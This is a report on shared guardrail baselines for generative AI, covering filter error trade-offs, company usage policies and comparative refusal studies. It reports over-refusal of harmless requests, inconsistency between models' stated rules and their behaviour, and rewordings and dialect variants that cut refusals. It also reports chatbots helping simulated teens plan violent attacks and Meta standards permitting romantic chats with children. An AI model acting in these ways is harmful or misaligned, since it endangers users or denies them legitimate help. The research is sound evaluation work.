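# Guardrail standards for generative AI: whether companies can share a baseline of output restrictions, and how bad outputs get corrected

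## What guardrails are and what a shared baseline would have to fix

An *output restriction* is a rule about what a generative AI system must not produce, such as bomb-making instructions or a sexual image of a real person who never consented to it. A *guardrail* is anything that enforces such a rule, whether it is trained into the model or added around it. Each *provider* (a company that develops a model or AI system and offers it to others) writes its own restrictions and builds its own guardrails, so a request that one company's chatbot refuses may get a full answer from another's. A *shared baseline* would be a minimum set of output restrictions that every provider in a market applies. It could also include a common test or a common procedure for correcting bad outputs.

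The World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024) distinguishes technical guardrails, which are tools and automated controls, from procedural guardrails, which depend on people following an established process. The Forum also complained of "guardrail ambiguity", meaning that people agreed guardrails mattered, but it was unclear who was responsible for them, how well they worked, or at what stage of a model's life they belonged. Following a single request is the quickest way to clear up the ambiguity.

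### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a student opens a homework app and types "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A good system answers with revision advice. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives this question as an example of a harmless prompt that a filter may mistake for talk of violence. The company behind the app is a *deployer*, meaning that it pays a provider for access to a language model it did not train.

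Before the student types anything, the provider has written a policy that lists *hazard categories*, which are classes of prohibited output such as hate speech or help with weapons. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, usually known as the generative AI profile. It advises companies to include criteria for the kinds of queries an application should refuse. A policy doesn't block any output by itself, so someone has to make the application follow rules such as "no help with explosives".

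Much of a model's tendency to refuse prohibited requests comes from *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on selected examples or on people's ratings of its answers. Its great advantage is that it also makes the model more likely to refuse prohibited requests in wordings that nobody wrote down in advance. But the model can also refuse a harmless question about a school test because it resembles a question about explosives. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so every deployer receives its effects. A deployer can weaken those effects by fine-tuning the model again, which is why NIST tells companies to verify that further tuning has not damaged the safety controls.

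The deployer then adds a system prompt, standing instructions that precede the user's message in every conversation. Here it might tell the model to act as a tutor for teenagers and keep to school subjects. The deployer can rewrite the prompt in minutes, but the model processes it as text, like the user's message, and a cleverly worded message can sometimes override it.

Many systems also run a *safety classifier*, a separate model that scores a request or an answer for prohibited content and can block it. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a secondary account of Meta's documentation, Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, handles images as well as text, and uses the hazard categories of the industry consortium MLCommons, plus one for abuse of code interpreters. Meta recommends in its documentation that its language models be run inside a larger system with such guardrails.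 The answers the student gets therefore also depend on the deployer, and Meta's own figures on refusals may not hold in a product with other prompts, filters or tuning.

An input classifier checks only the question, which here contains the word "bomb", while an output classifier can check the answer, which is about flashcards and sleep. *Safe responses matter* (2026) describes OutGuard, an output classifier meant to reduce mistaken refusals. It consists of small classifiers that each compute a score from the model's internal activations. A score above a preset threshold counts as a vote that the answer is safe, and the system releases the answer if more than half of the classifiers vote that it is safe.

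Action against accounts comes last. A provider that logs requests can warn, limit or ban a user who keeps asking for prohibited material, but only if the requests pass through its own servers. The World Economic Forum noted that when anyone can download a model, its creator has trouble tracking use and users may bypass the guardrails. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, adds that a developer that has released a model's weights openly cannot shut down the systems others build with them. The partnership, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, therefore asks developers of open models to build in safety features that users cannot easily remove. A baseline that required account bans or server-side filters would not work for models that people download and run themselves.

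### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier usually returns a score, not a verdict. Someone at the company chooses a threshold, and (if a high score means danger) the system blocks whatever scores above it. A *false positive* is a harmless item that the filter blocks. A *false negative* is a prohibited item that it lets through. The corresponding rates have different denominators:

- false-positive rate = harmless items blocked ÷ all harmless items
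- false-negative rate = prohibited items released ÷ all prohibited items

Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives and adds false positives. Raising it does the reverse. Only a better classifier improves both.

Users experience false positives as *over-refusal*, the refusal of requests that the provider's own rules allow, and it can be severe. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a model on 100 harmless prompts under different safeguards and counted every prompt that went unanswered, whether a filter or the model itself was responsible. The unprotected model refused 8. Adding a guard model raised the number unanswered to 26. Adding only a prompt that primed the model to refuse raised it from 8 to 39, and since no filter was involved, the whole increase came from the model's own refusals.

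Rates like these can mislead when violations are rare. In a made-up example, a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, 100 of which break a rule, and the company has two filters it could run on them.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rule-breaking answers caught | 95% | 80% |
| Share of harmless answers blocked | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Rule-breaking answers caught | 95 | 80 |
| Rule-breaking answers released | 5 | 20 |
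| Harmless answers blocked | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Share of all blocks that were correct | about 2% | about 14% |

Filter A wrongly blocks half a percent of harmless answers, but about 98 of every 100 answers it blocks are harmless. Only 100 of the million answers broke the rule, and half a percent of the rest is about 5,000 answers. If 10,000 had broken the rule, about two in three of the answers the filter blocked would have been actual violations.

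Moving from filter B to filter A stops 15 more bad answers but also blocks about 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 for each bad answer stopped. That is probably worthwhile if the bad answer helps someone make a nerve agent, but not if it contains a swear word. The written rule does not determine which filter a company uses, so two companies can publish the same rule, choose different filters, and end up with quite different guardrails.

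A company that runs both filters still faces the choice. If the filters' errors were independent, the two together would catch 99 of the 100 bad answers and block about 5,500 harmless ones. Real filters may well make more of the same errors, since developers often train them on similar data.

### Three things a baseline could fix

People who call for a common standard may have in mind any of three different projects: a list of prohibited outputs, a test with a pass mark, or a procedure for finding and correcting failures.

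A common list needs definitions that two reasonable people would apply the same way. For some categories, criminal law already provides most of the definition. NIST advises companies to prevent their systems from generating child sexual abuse material, *non-consensual intimate imagery* (sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or spread without that person's consent), and content that violates the law. The last item is harder to apply consistently because laws differ between countries. Hateful content is even harder to define. NIST cites it as an example of a complex societal construct and suggests that companies draw on subject experts when they try to measure it.

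A list also needs someone to enforce it, or it only states intentions. Even an enforced list doesn't settle how often a system may fail, so the companies with Filter A and Filter B could both sign the same wording. Writing "never" into it would not help much, since both filters release some rule-breaking answers, as any real filter will.

A shared test measures failure, typically as a *violation rate*, the share of tested answers that break the rule. Someone has to write the test prompts and keep them secret, because a provider that has the questions can train on them. NIST launched a testbed programme in July 2026 that evaluates models on sequestered data, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A human or automated judge has to grade the answers. Someone must also choose the pass mark and have the power to act on a system that misses it.

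Test results depend heavily on the choice of test material. On a test of 1,000 rule-breaking answers and 1,000 harmless ones, the invented Filter A would block 950 of the rule-breaking answers and 5 of the harmless ones, while the invented Filter B would block 800 and perhaps one. Filter A looks clearly better on this test, which doesn't show the 5,000 people with blocked answers. A pass mark that counted only missed violations would push every provider towards Filter A. Over-refusal scores are just as sensitive to the choice of prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the refusal-priming prompt produced false refusals on 39% of the 100 matched prompts and 86% of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

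Passing a test also gives little evidence of how a system will handle requests that the test leaves out. NIST notes that systems which restrict their outputs may still give harmful recommendations in response to less explicit or novel prompts, and that laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The choice of what to test also matters, because a bare model lacks the deployer's system prompt and filters, which are part of the product people use.

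A shared procedure assumes that some bad outputs will get through and sets out what happens afterwards. A *feedback loop* is the process by which ratings, reports or logs of bad outputs lead to a change in the system. A standard for it needs a definition of a reportable failure, a channel that users can find, a deadline, and an inspector who can check that the repair was made. NIST covers part of this by suggesting that an incident report should at least identify the system, the reporter, the date, the impact and the people affected, and that companies should measure how quickly a system improves after a security incident.

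Procedures can require very little. Partnership on AI separates "baseline" practices, its suggested minimum, from "recommended" ones that go further. For specialised models with open weights, the baseline includes clear feedback channels, but a process for reviewing the feedback is only recommended. For more capable open models, the baseline also includes monitoring what users report and having a way to respond. Even a strict procedure does not define what is prohibited or how many failures are too many, and it usually starts after someone has received the bad output.

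A baseline can also standardise too much. NIST warns of "algorithmic monocultures" in areas such as employment and lending, where many organisations that rely on the same algorithm can all fail together. If every provider met a baseline by installing the same classifier, a phrasing that got past it in one product would get past it in all of them. This is a reason for companies to share the rule or the test but choose their own filters.

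### The NIST profile as an early example

NIST published its generative AI profile in July 2024, after consulting a public working group, as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile names twelve risks. Several directly concern output restrictions, including dangerous, violent or hateful content and obscene, degrading or abusive content, while others, such as the environmental impact of training, are unrelated. The profile then lists suggested actions in tables and labels each action with the risks it addresses.

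As a baseline, the profile covers procedure in more detail than outputs. Its list of outputs to prevent is short and relies on existing law, while its procedural advice covers content filters, human moderation, incident analysis and plans to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. It sets no common threshold for release and says each organisation should establish its own minimum thresholds and check them before approving one. Use is voluntary, and NIST adds that not every action applies to every organisation. A provider with Filter A and a provider with Filter B could therefore both follow the profile faithfully.

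In June 2026, the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the profile, but with a notice that the agency was revising the parent framework. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) gave some of the background in August: in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction concerns the parent framework, but the profile includes information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts among its twelve risks, so a similar revision would remove some of its content.

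NIST's newer work has mostly concerned procedure. On 16 October 2026, it published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, together with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and apply chiefly to AI agents that take significant uninstructed actions during training or evaluation. A chatbot that gives a user a prohibited image on request is a different problem, which NIST may address elsewhere. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update its core incident-response guidance and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

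## How companies' written rules and default filters differ

NIST leaves most of the list of prohibited outputs to the companies, so a shared list would be much easier to reach if the companies' own lists already agreed. In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Yi Zeng and colleagues (2024) read the usage rules of nine developers, along with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and sorted every prohibition they found into one list of risk categories. The companies mostly agreed on a few broad headings but often disagreed about what belonged under them. This is still roughly true in late 2026, although some headings have changed.

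### How the 2024 study compared the rules

The researchers collected 16 company documents. Some were terms for all users of a company's services, and others were licences for downloadable models. They grouped the documents into 13 sets, with two sets each for OpenAI, Meta, Google and DeepSeek, so "12 of 13" in their results refers to sets, not companies.

They then went through every line by hand, because a language model might add rules that weren't in the text. The hard part was deciding when two differently worded bans meant the same thing. OpenAI, for instance, prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's rules for its downloadable Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession, and mentioned accounting. The researchers counted legal, medical and financial advice as shared ground and listed accounting separately,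 because no other developer named it.

The researchers ended up with 314 specific categories, which they grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four. The 314 is a little inflated because about two fifths of the categories are combinations. Pairing each type of discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as caste or pregnancy, produced 60 categories, and pairing privacy violations with types of personal data produced another 72.

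The choice of companies probably makes the industry look more uniform than it was. Zeng and colleagues left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and the Chinese developer 01.AI because their policies were too general to add any categories. Elon Musk's xAI was not in the sample either.

### What nearly everyone prohibited in 2024

Four of the 45 broader categories appeared in all 13 sets: privacy violations, misuse of sensitive types of data, harassment, and a catch-all for other criminal activity. Three more appeared in 12: celebrating suffering, monetised sexual content, and child sexual abuse content. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had the only set without a rule on child sexual abuse content. This doesn't mean Baidu allowed such material, because its terms included the catch-all for crimes. The study recorded what companies wrote down, and a company can forbid something without naming it.

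Other categories were rare. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically covered non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI's 2024 policy covered discouraging people from voting. Only DeepSeek and Baidu had rules against offensive language and "disrupting social order", probably because of Chinese regulation. No company had a rule against using AI to disempower workers, although a 2023 White House executive order had raised the problem.

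Companies defined even the popular categories differently. The researchers found 11 kinds of harassment across the policies, including threats, shaming, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company listed more than six. Under "celebrating suffering", the Canadian developer Cohere banned belittling victims or violent events. The French developer Mistral banned denying well-documented atrocities such as the Holocaust, while DeepSeek and Baidu banned whitewashing acts of war or aggression. An essay that glorifies an old invasion without denying any of the killing would clearly break the Chinese companies' rule, might break Cohere's, and would not break Mistral's.

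This makes it hard to build a common test from the companies' existing rules. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) built one on the 314 categories, but a model can fail a question on that test without breaking any rule its developer has written.

### The rules in late 2026

Companies rewrite their usage policies often. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force that month dates from 12 November, according to *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, dates from August. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the four, last modified in December 2024.

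| | Sexual content between adults | Political persuasion | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No general ban | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans development, procurement and use, including conventional weapons |
| Anthropic | Bans explicit content, including erotic chat | Bans deception and voter suppression, but not campaigning itself | Bans design and production in detail, and illegal acquisition |
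| Google | Bans explicit content, with possible exceptions | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | No separate clause, but bans help with violence, terrorism and illegal goods |
| SpaceXSI | No clause on fictional adults | No clause on campaigning | Bans developing biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons |

Suppose a novelist wants help with an explicit sex scene between two adult characters. Anthropic prohibits depictions of sex acts. Google prohibits content made for sexual gratification but says it may make exceptions for artistic reasons, so the scene might qualify. OpenAI bans sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and sexual content involving minors, none of which covers an ordinary love scene. SpaceXSI has no rule against the scene either, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) warn that the service may respond with "sexual situations" if users choose certain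 features or write suggestively. When people use SpaceXSI's chatbot, Grok, on the social network X, X's own terms apply instead.

All four companies prohibit sexual images of real people who have not consented. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues found such a rule only at Stability AI. They suggested that developers of text-only models had little reason to write one, but image generation has since become a normal chatbot feature. SpaceXSI specifically bans "undressing or nudifying real persons", which people had used Grok to do. Of the output restrictions in these documents, this one has moved furthest towards a shared baseline.

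Political persuasion is a harder case. OpenAI prohibits a campaign manager from using its tools to write fifty versions of an honest fundraising email, each for a different group of voters. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale, and bans messages tailored to particular groups even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. The manager may still use the tools to draft a speech for the candidate or brainstorm slogans. OpenAI says it has these restrictions because the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI.

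Anthropic also used to prohibit all types of lobbying and campaign content, but its *Usage policy update* explained that it was reconsidering this ban. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that users had complained that the old rules got in the way of legitimate research and writing. Anthropic now prohibits fake personas, hidden sponsorship, false claims about candidates and automated messages that conceal their artificial origin. The fifty emails appear acceptable if they are truthful and openly come from the campaign. Google and SpaceXSI have no rule that would obviously stop them, though SpaceXSI requires people to be open about their use of AI.

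OpenAI objects to the scale of the messages, while Anthropic objects to deception. Both positions are reasonable, so better drafting would not resolve the difference. A shared baseline could prohibit deceptive campaign material, where the companies' rules already overlap, but the companies would have to choose one position on honest mass persuasion or leave it out.

The companies' rules are more alike on the most dangerous technical help. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all name biological and chemical weapons in their rules. Google has no weapons clause, but it prohibits facilitating terrorism and lists instructions for synthesising illegal or regulated substances as an example of prohibited content. The rules differ again on ordinary weapons. An engineer at a licensed manufacturer who asked for help designing a rifle part would break OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, but not SpaceXSI's weapons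 clause, which covers only weapons of mass destruction. A hunter who asked for help buying a legal rifle could break OpenAI's ban on weapons "procurement", but Anthropic prohibits only illegal purchases.

Most of these rules also have exceptions. Anthropic lets security and life-science researchers apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes, and it may tailor its restrictions in contracts with some governments. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, and it has separate arrangements for approved national security uses. Google allows exceptions for educational, scientific and artistic purposes or for a substantial public benefit. Two companies with the same rule against finding software vulnerabilities could therefore give the same security researcher different levels of access.

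Meta is harder to place in the table because it offers its own chatbots and has also released models for people to run themselves. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* governs the downloadable models and prohibits unlawful uses such as terrorism and the exploitation of children. Meta is less able to monitor people who use the downloadable models than people who use its own AI service. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues found that Meta's rules for the downloadable Llama models were more detailed than its terms for that service.

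### Rules for users and rules for the model

These policies all govern how people may use a service, so they are only indirect evidence of what a model will refuse. OpenAI bans academic dishonesty, but a request for 800 words on *Hamlet* usually gives a model no sign of whether the person will hand them in as homework. Conversely, Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer does not in itself mean they have broken its policy.

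Readers need the guidance a company uses in fine-tuning to know how it wants its model to behave. OpenAI publishes such guidance as the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). People who write example answers or grade a model's answers can use such a document to decide which answer the training should reward.

When OpenAI revised its Model Spec, it said the model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists other rules. They allowed the model to produce erotica or gore only in appropriate contexts and barred it from helping with targeted manipulation of political views. The model could still transform restricted material, for example by translating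 a text the user supplied.

These rules are quite different from the usage policy, which has no general restriction on erotica. Someone who read only that policy might expect the model to write erotica for any adult who asked. The political rules differ for a more practical reason. A model drafting one campaign email may be unable to detect that the user has already asked for forty-nine others, so OpenAI has to enforce a ban on producing such emails at scale largely by monitoring accounts.

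Anthropic calls its training document a constitution. In the method it introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and Anthropic then trains it on the rewritten answers. A model also judges which of two answers better follows the principles, and those judgements replace many of the human ratings. The wording of the principles therefore affects the model more directly than if human raters interpreted them first, although the training examples still matter a great deal.

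Meta did not publish the corresponding standards for its chatbots, which became public in August 2025 because the news agency Reuters obtained them. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, the standards allowed chatbots to engage a child in romantic conversation, but not to describe sexual actions to a child during roleplay or describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called several sections erroneous, and deleted the ones that permitted flirting and romantic roleplay with children.

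Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company's policies prohibited content that sexualises children but conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*. Meta did not change some other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to provide the updated document.

This is the most worrying case of the group for a shared baseline. According to Stone, Meta already had the right rule. An inspector who compared that rule with a common list would have passed the company, even though its chatbot standards permitted some of what the rule was supposed to prevent. Any serious check of a baseline would need to include the guidance that staff and contractors work from, and preferably the model's actual answers.

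### Filters that customers can change

The deployer's settings come on top of the provider's rules. Slack, the workplace messaging service, builds AI features on language models, and it adds its own instructions, link filtering and checks on the format of answers. It also has content safety filters for its Slackbot assistant, for search and for a tool that creates automated workflows. The people who administer a company's Slack account choose one of three settings, which Slack describes as follows:

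- *Default* is meant to block prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity.
- *Maximum* also targets the profiling of employees, such as questions about their performance or membership of a protected class.
- *None* removes the content safety filters and leaves Slack's other protections in place.

The name "None" is slightly misleading, because the underlying model still refuses whatever it was fine-tuned to refuse. A request for explosives instructions may well fail on every setting. The setting matters more for borderline requests. Slack says administrators may want to change it to stop the filters from blocking legitimate work, such as policy questions or searches for security information. A security team that routinely reads about attacks has a good reason to choose None, and a human resources department may have an equally good reason to choose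 Maximum.

Employees of two firms can therefore get different answers from the same Slack feature and model, even if neither firm nor the model's provider has broken a rule. A baseline would have to specify whether it applies to the default setting or to the weakest one a customer can select. If it covered only the default, an administrator could switch part of it off. Applying it to the weakest setting would take away some of the flexibility that customers like the security team have now, unless the baseline were very short.

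### What companies keep private

In 2023, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) examined the policies of ten leading developers. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the prohibitions, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Companies now explain somewhat more. Google says on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page that it uses both automated systems and human review to find misuse. OpenAI and SpaceXSI tell users that they can appeal, and Anthropic lists the penalties it may impose, from a warning to termination of access.

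The usage policies of the four companies in the table do not give filter thresholds, error rates, the number of people each rule has affected, or the names of customers who have received exceptions. Slack describes what each setting is intended to block, but not how often it does so. An outsider can compare the wording of two companies' rules on hate speech, but cannot tell from these documents which company blocks more hate speech or which mistakenly blocks more harmless discussion of racism.

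### Where the rules really agree

The current policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI all prohibit the sexual exploitation of children, intimate images of real people without their consent, support for terrorism, malicious hacking, fraud, deceptive impersonation and attempts to get around safeguards. Each also has a rule against promoting serious self-harm, though the wording varies. A shared list of these items would require little change to the companies' published rules. Much of it covers conduct that is already criminal in many countries, which probably explains why the companies agree.

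Not all four policies ban hate speech. Google bans it by name, and Anthropic bans inciting or promoting hateful behaviour. OpenAI's usage policy mentions only hate-based violence, although the earlier Model Spec instructed the model to avoid hateful content about protected groups. SpaceXSI's policy doesn't mention hate.

Harassment was one of the four categories that every company covered in 2024, but companies can cover it with very different rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each prohibit harassment in general. SpaceXSI does not use the word, but it bans stalking and doxxing. Zeng and colleagues counted doxxing as a kind of harassment, so they would probably have counted SpaceXSI as covering the category. A user who asked Grok for a page of cruel jokes about a classmate's appearance, without private details, might break none of SpaceXSI's specific rules.

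## What happens when many chatbots get the same request

Even a clear written rule doesn't show how often a company's chatbot follows it, so researchers send the same requests to several chatbots and count the refusals. Several studies since 2025 have found large differences between companies, between models from the same company, and between two wordings of the same question. It is much harder to tell whether these differences leave some people worse off, because nearly all of the research ends when the chatbot replies.

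### Encyclopedia articles on contested subjects

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tested chatbots with material that should cause hardly any refusals. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social and political topics and asked each model to repeat every article word for word. They ran this test roughly every two weeks between July and September 2025 on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and, after its release in August, GPT-5. They also tested the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, giving it the articles in English and in a Chinese translation. They also ran the articles through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a safety classifier that developers can use separately.

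| System | Refused or flagged, all articles | Refused or flagged, Chinese sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

The right-hand column covers 20 topics that earlier research found heavily censored on the Chinese web. DeepSeek refused almost a third of the articles on these topics, which probably account for most of its refusals. Its overall rate is lower than GPT-4.1's, so the overall column alone would make it look like the more open of the two. GPT-4.1 most often refused articles about American political figures, especially Joe Biden. About four fifths of the moderation endpoint's flags were for violence. One of the texts it flagged described the car crash that killed Biden's first wife and daughter.

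These counts include some refusals that may have nothing to do with the subject. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the article's length, although the model repeated many longer articles. The counts also leave out failures in which a model substituted different text. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it produced different text that called the island an "inalienable part of China". A reader might not notice such substitutions.

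Refusals also changed from week to week. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on articles about abortion rose from zero to 20%, though OpenAI had announced no change on the topic. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication that week, but the researchers say they can only speculate about a connection.

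The jump to 20% came from just two articles, so the researchers repeated some requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the article "Abortion" 88 times and never refused one on skilled workers. It refused an article on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had repeated that article in the regular rounds. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 switched between answering and refusing on 173 articles, and DeepSeek did so on only three in Chinese. Anyone running a shared test would need to ask each question many times, and again after a few weeks. Dai and colleagues estimated that even asking the three chat models each question once a week would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year.

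### Requests that models are supposed to refuse

Wikipedia articles can reveal excessive caution, but not how systems handle dangerous requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, counting four models twice because they ran them with and without step-by-step reasoning. On average, the models complied fully or partly with 21% of the prompts. The rate ranged from 8% (about 16 prompts) for Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to 38% (about 76 prompts) for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode.

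The models were most alike on the worst requests. They declined 95% of prompts about violent crimes and 92% of those about sex-related crimes, but only 47% of those asking for specialised advice. Companies' written rules show much the same pattern, matching on extreme cases and differing on the rest. Because all the prompts were harmful, a model that refused everything would have scored zero, so the low score for Llama 3.1 8B doesn't make it the best model.

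Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested whether models do what they say they will do. She asked four models to describe their rules for 45 categories of harmful request, including any exceptions. Then, in separate conversations, she sent them 450 requests classed as clearly harmful in a standard benchmark, along with 20 reworded variants of each. Including two further sets of prompts, the study produced 47,496 results.

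| Model | Categories it said it would always refuse (of 45) | Original requests refused | Reworded requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 20 | 94% | 75% |

A regulator who asked a chatbot for its rules would learn fairly little about its behaviour. DeepSeek and Llama described the most absolute rules but refused no more of the requests than GPT-4.1, which usually described rules with exceptions. In 13 categories, OpenAI's o4-mini, which works through a problem in steps before answering, gave answers too vague to classify, sometimes because it declined to discuss its policy. All four models described the same type of rule in only five categories.

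An answer that breaks a model's stated rules is not always dangerous. DeepSeek's stated rule was to always refuse requests for religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, which most people would consider harmless. Mittal also used DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge ambiguous answers and described it as external to the models under test, but it was one of those four models. A second judge agreed with 87% of DeepSeek's classifications of the stated rules, but that check did not cover DeepSeek's judgements of the answers.

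### When refusing protects against wrong answers

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in what OpenAI (2025) called a first-of-its-kind joint evaluation. OpenAI's tests included a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines a factual question because it may not know the answer. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that Anthropic's Claude models declined more often than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which gave more false answers, particularly when they could not search the web. When the Claude models answered despite being uncertain, their accuracy was low.

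Suppose a cautious system answers 30 of 100 hard questions and gets 18 right, while a bolder one answers 90 and gets 50 right. The bolder system gives its user 32 more correct answers and 28 more wrong ones. That trade-off is good for a pub quiz but terrible for a nurse checking a dose. A baseline that rewarded only fewer refusals would push every provider towards the bolder system, whatever people used it for.

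*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which included tests of whether models would support misuse. According to eWeek, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were the most likely to comply with malicious prompts, while Claude and o3 resisted more often. This seems to contradict Mittal, who found o4-mini the strictest of her four models by a wide margin.

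The tests used different prompts, but the guardrails around the models probably affected the results too. Mittal used o4-mini through Microsoft's Azure service and counted requests blocked by Azure's own filter as refusals. Bowman and colleagues had switched off some of the safeguards outside the models. The same model can therefore appear stricter in one test than in another.

### Ten chatbots and requests about violence

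The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN tested finished products. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* reports that they ran 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, split evenly between the United States and Ireland. The scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and bombings. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, showed signs of distress, and asked about past attacks before asking about targets and weapons.

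Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity assisted users 100% of the time and Meta AI 97%, and that Claude discouraged users in 76% of cases. The Indian Express notes that Character.AI, which lets people talk to role-playing characters, went beyond giving information and encouraged violence seven times.

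Gizmodo judged the findings alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour, which is fair. With 18 scenarios, the difference between Perplexity and Meta AI means almost nothing. Perplexity and Claude differ by too much for chance to explain, although a different set of scenarios might change the size of the gap.

The results look very different from those of Li and colleagues, whose models declined 95% of prompts about violent crimes. This is probably because Li and colleagues sent single, openly harmful requests, while the CCDH and CNN researchers spread signs of their intent over a conversation. If a system didn't take the earlier messages into account, a question about a building or a rifle might have passed as ordinary. A chatbot could easily pass a shared test of one-line requests and still fail in this kind of conversation. In November 2026, ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable'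 attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) also reported worrying results from a test of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini by the US Government Accountability Office.

### Who gets which answer

If small changes in wording alter a chatbot's answers, people who write differently will often get different treatment. The clearest evidence is that DeepSeek refused about the same share of Wikipedia articles in English and Chinese but tended to refuse different ones. In English it more often refused articles on free speech and liberalism in China, and in Chinese it more often refused those on the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

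Dai and colleagues also found that DeepSeek was more likely in English than in Chinese to give a reason for refusing, and more likely to reproduce the whole text when it did not refuse. In an early trial about Taiwan in February 2025, it refused in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but answered in Russian.

The evidence on dialect and spelling is weaker. Mittal's reworded requests included some in dialect, some with misspellings and some in translation, and all four models refused the reworded requests less often. If the drop applies to dialect, dialect speakers would be refused less often when they ask for something dangerous. But her refusal rates pool all the variants, so they don't show how much dialect mattered, and the variants are rewrites of benchmark questions, not messages from real speakers.

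The scoring may also exaggerate the drop. Mittal's software looked for 48 refusal phrases and counted a substantial answer without any of them as compliance. Her examples of these phrases are all in English. If the full list was too, a polite refusal in Chinese would have counted as compliance.

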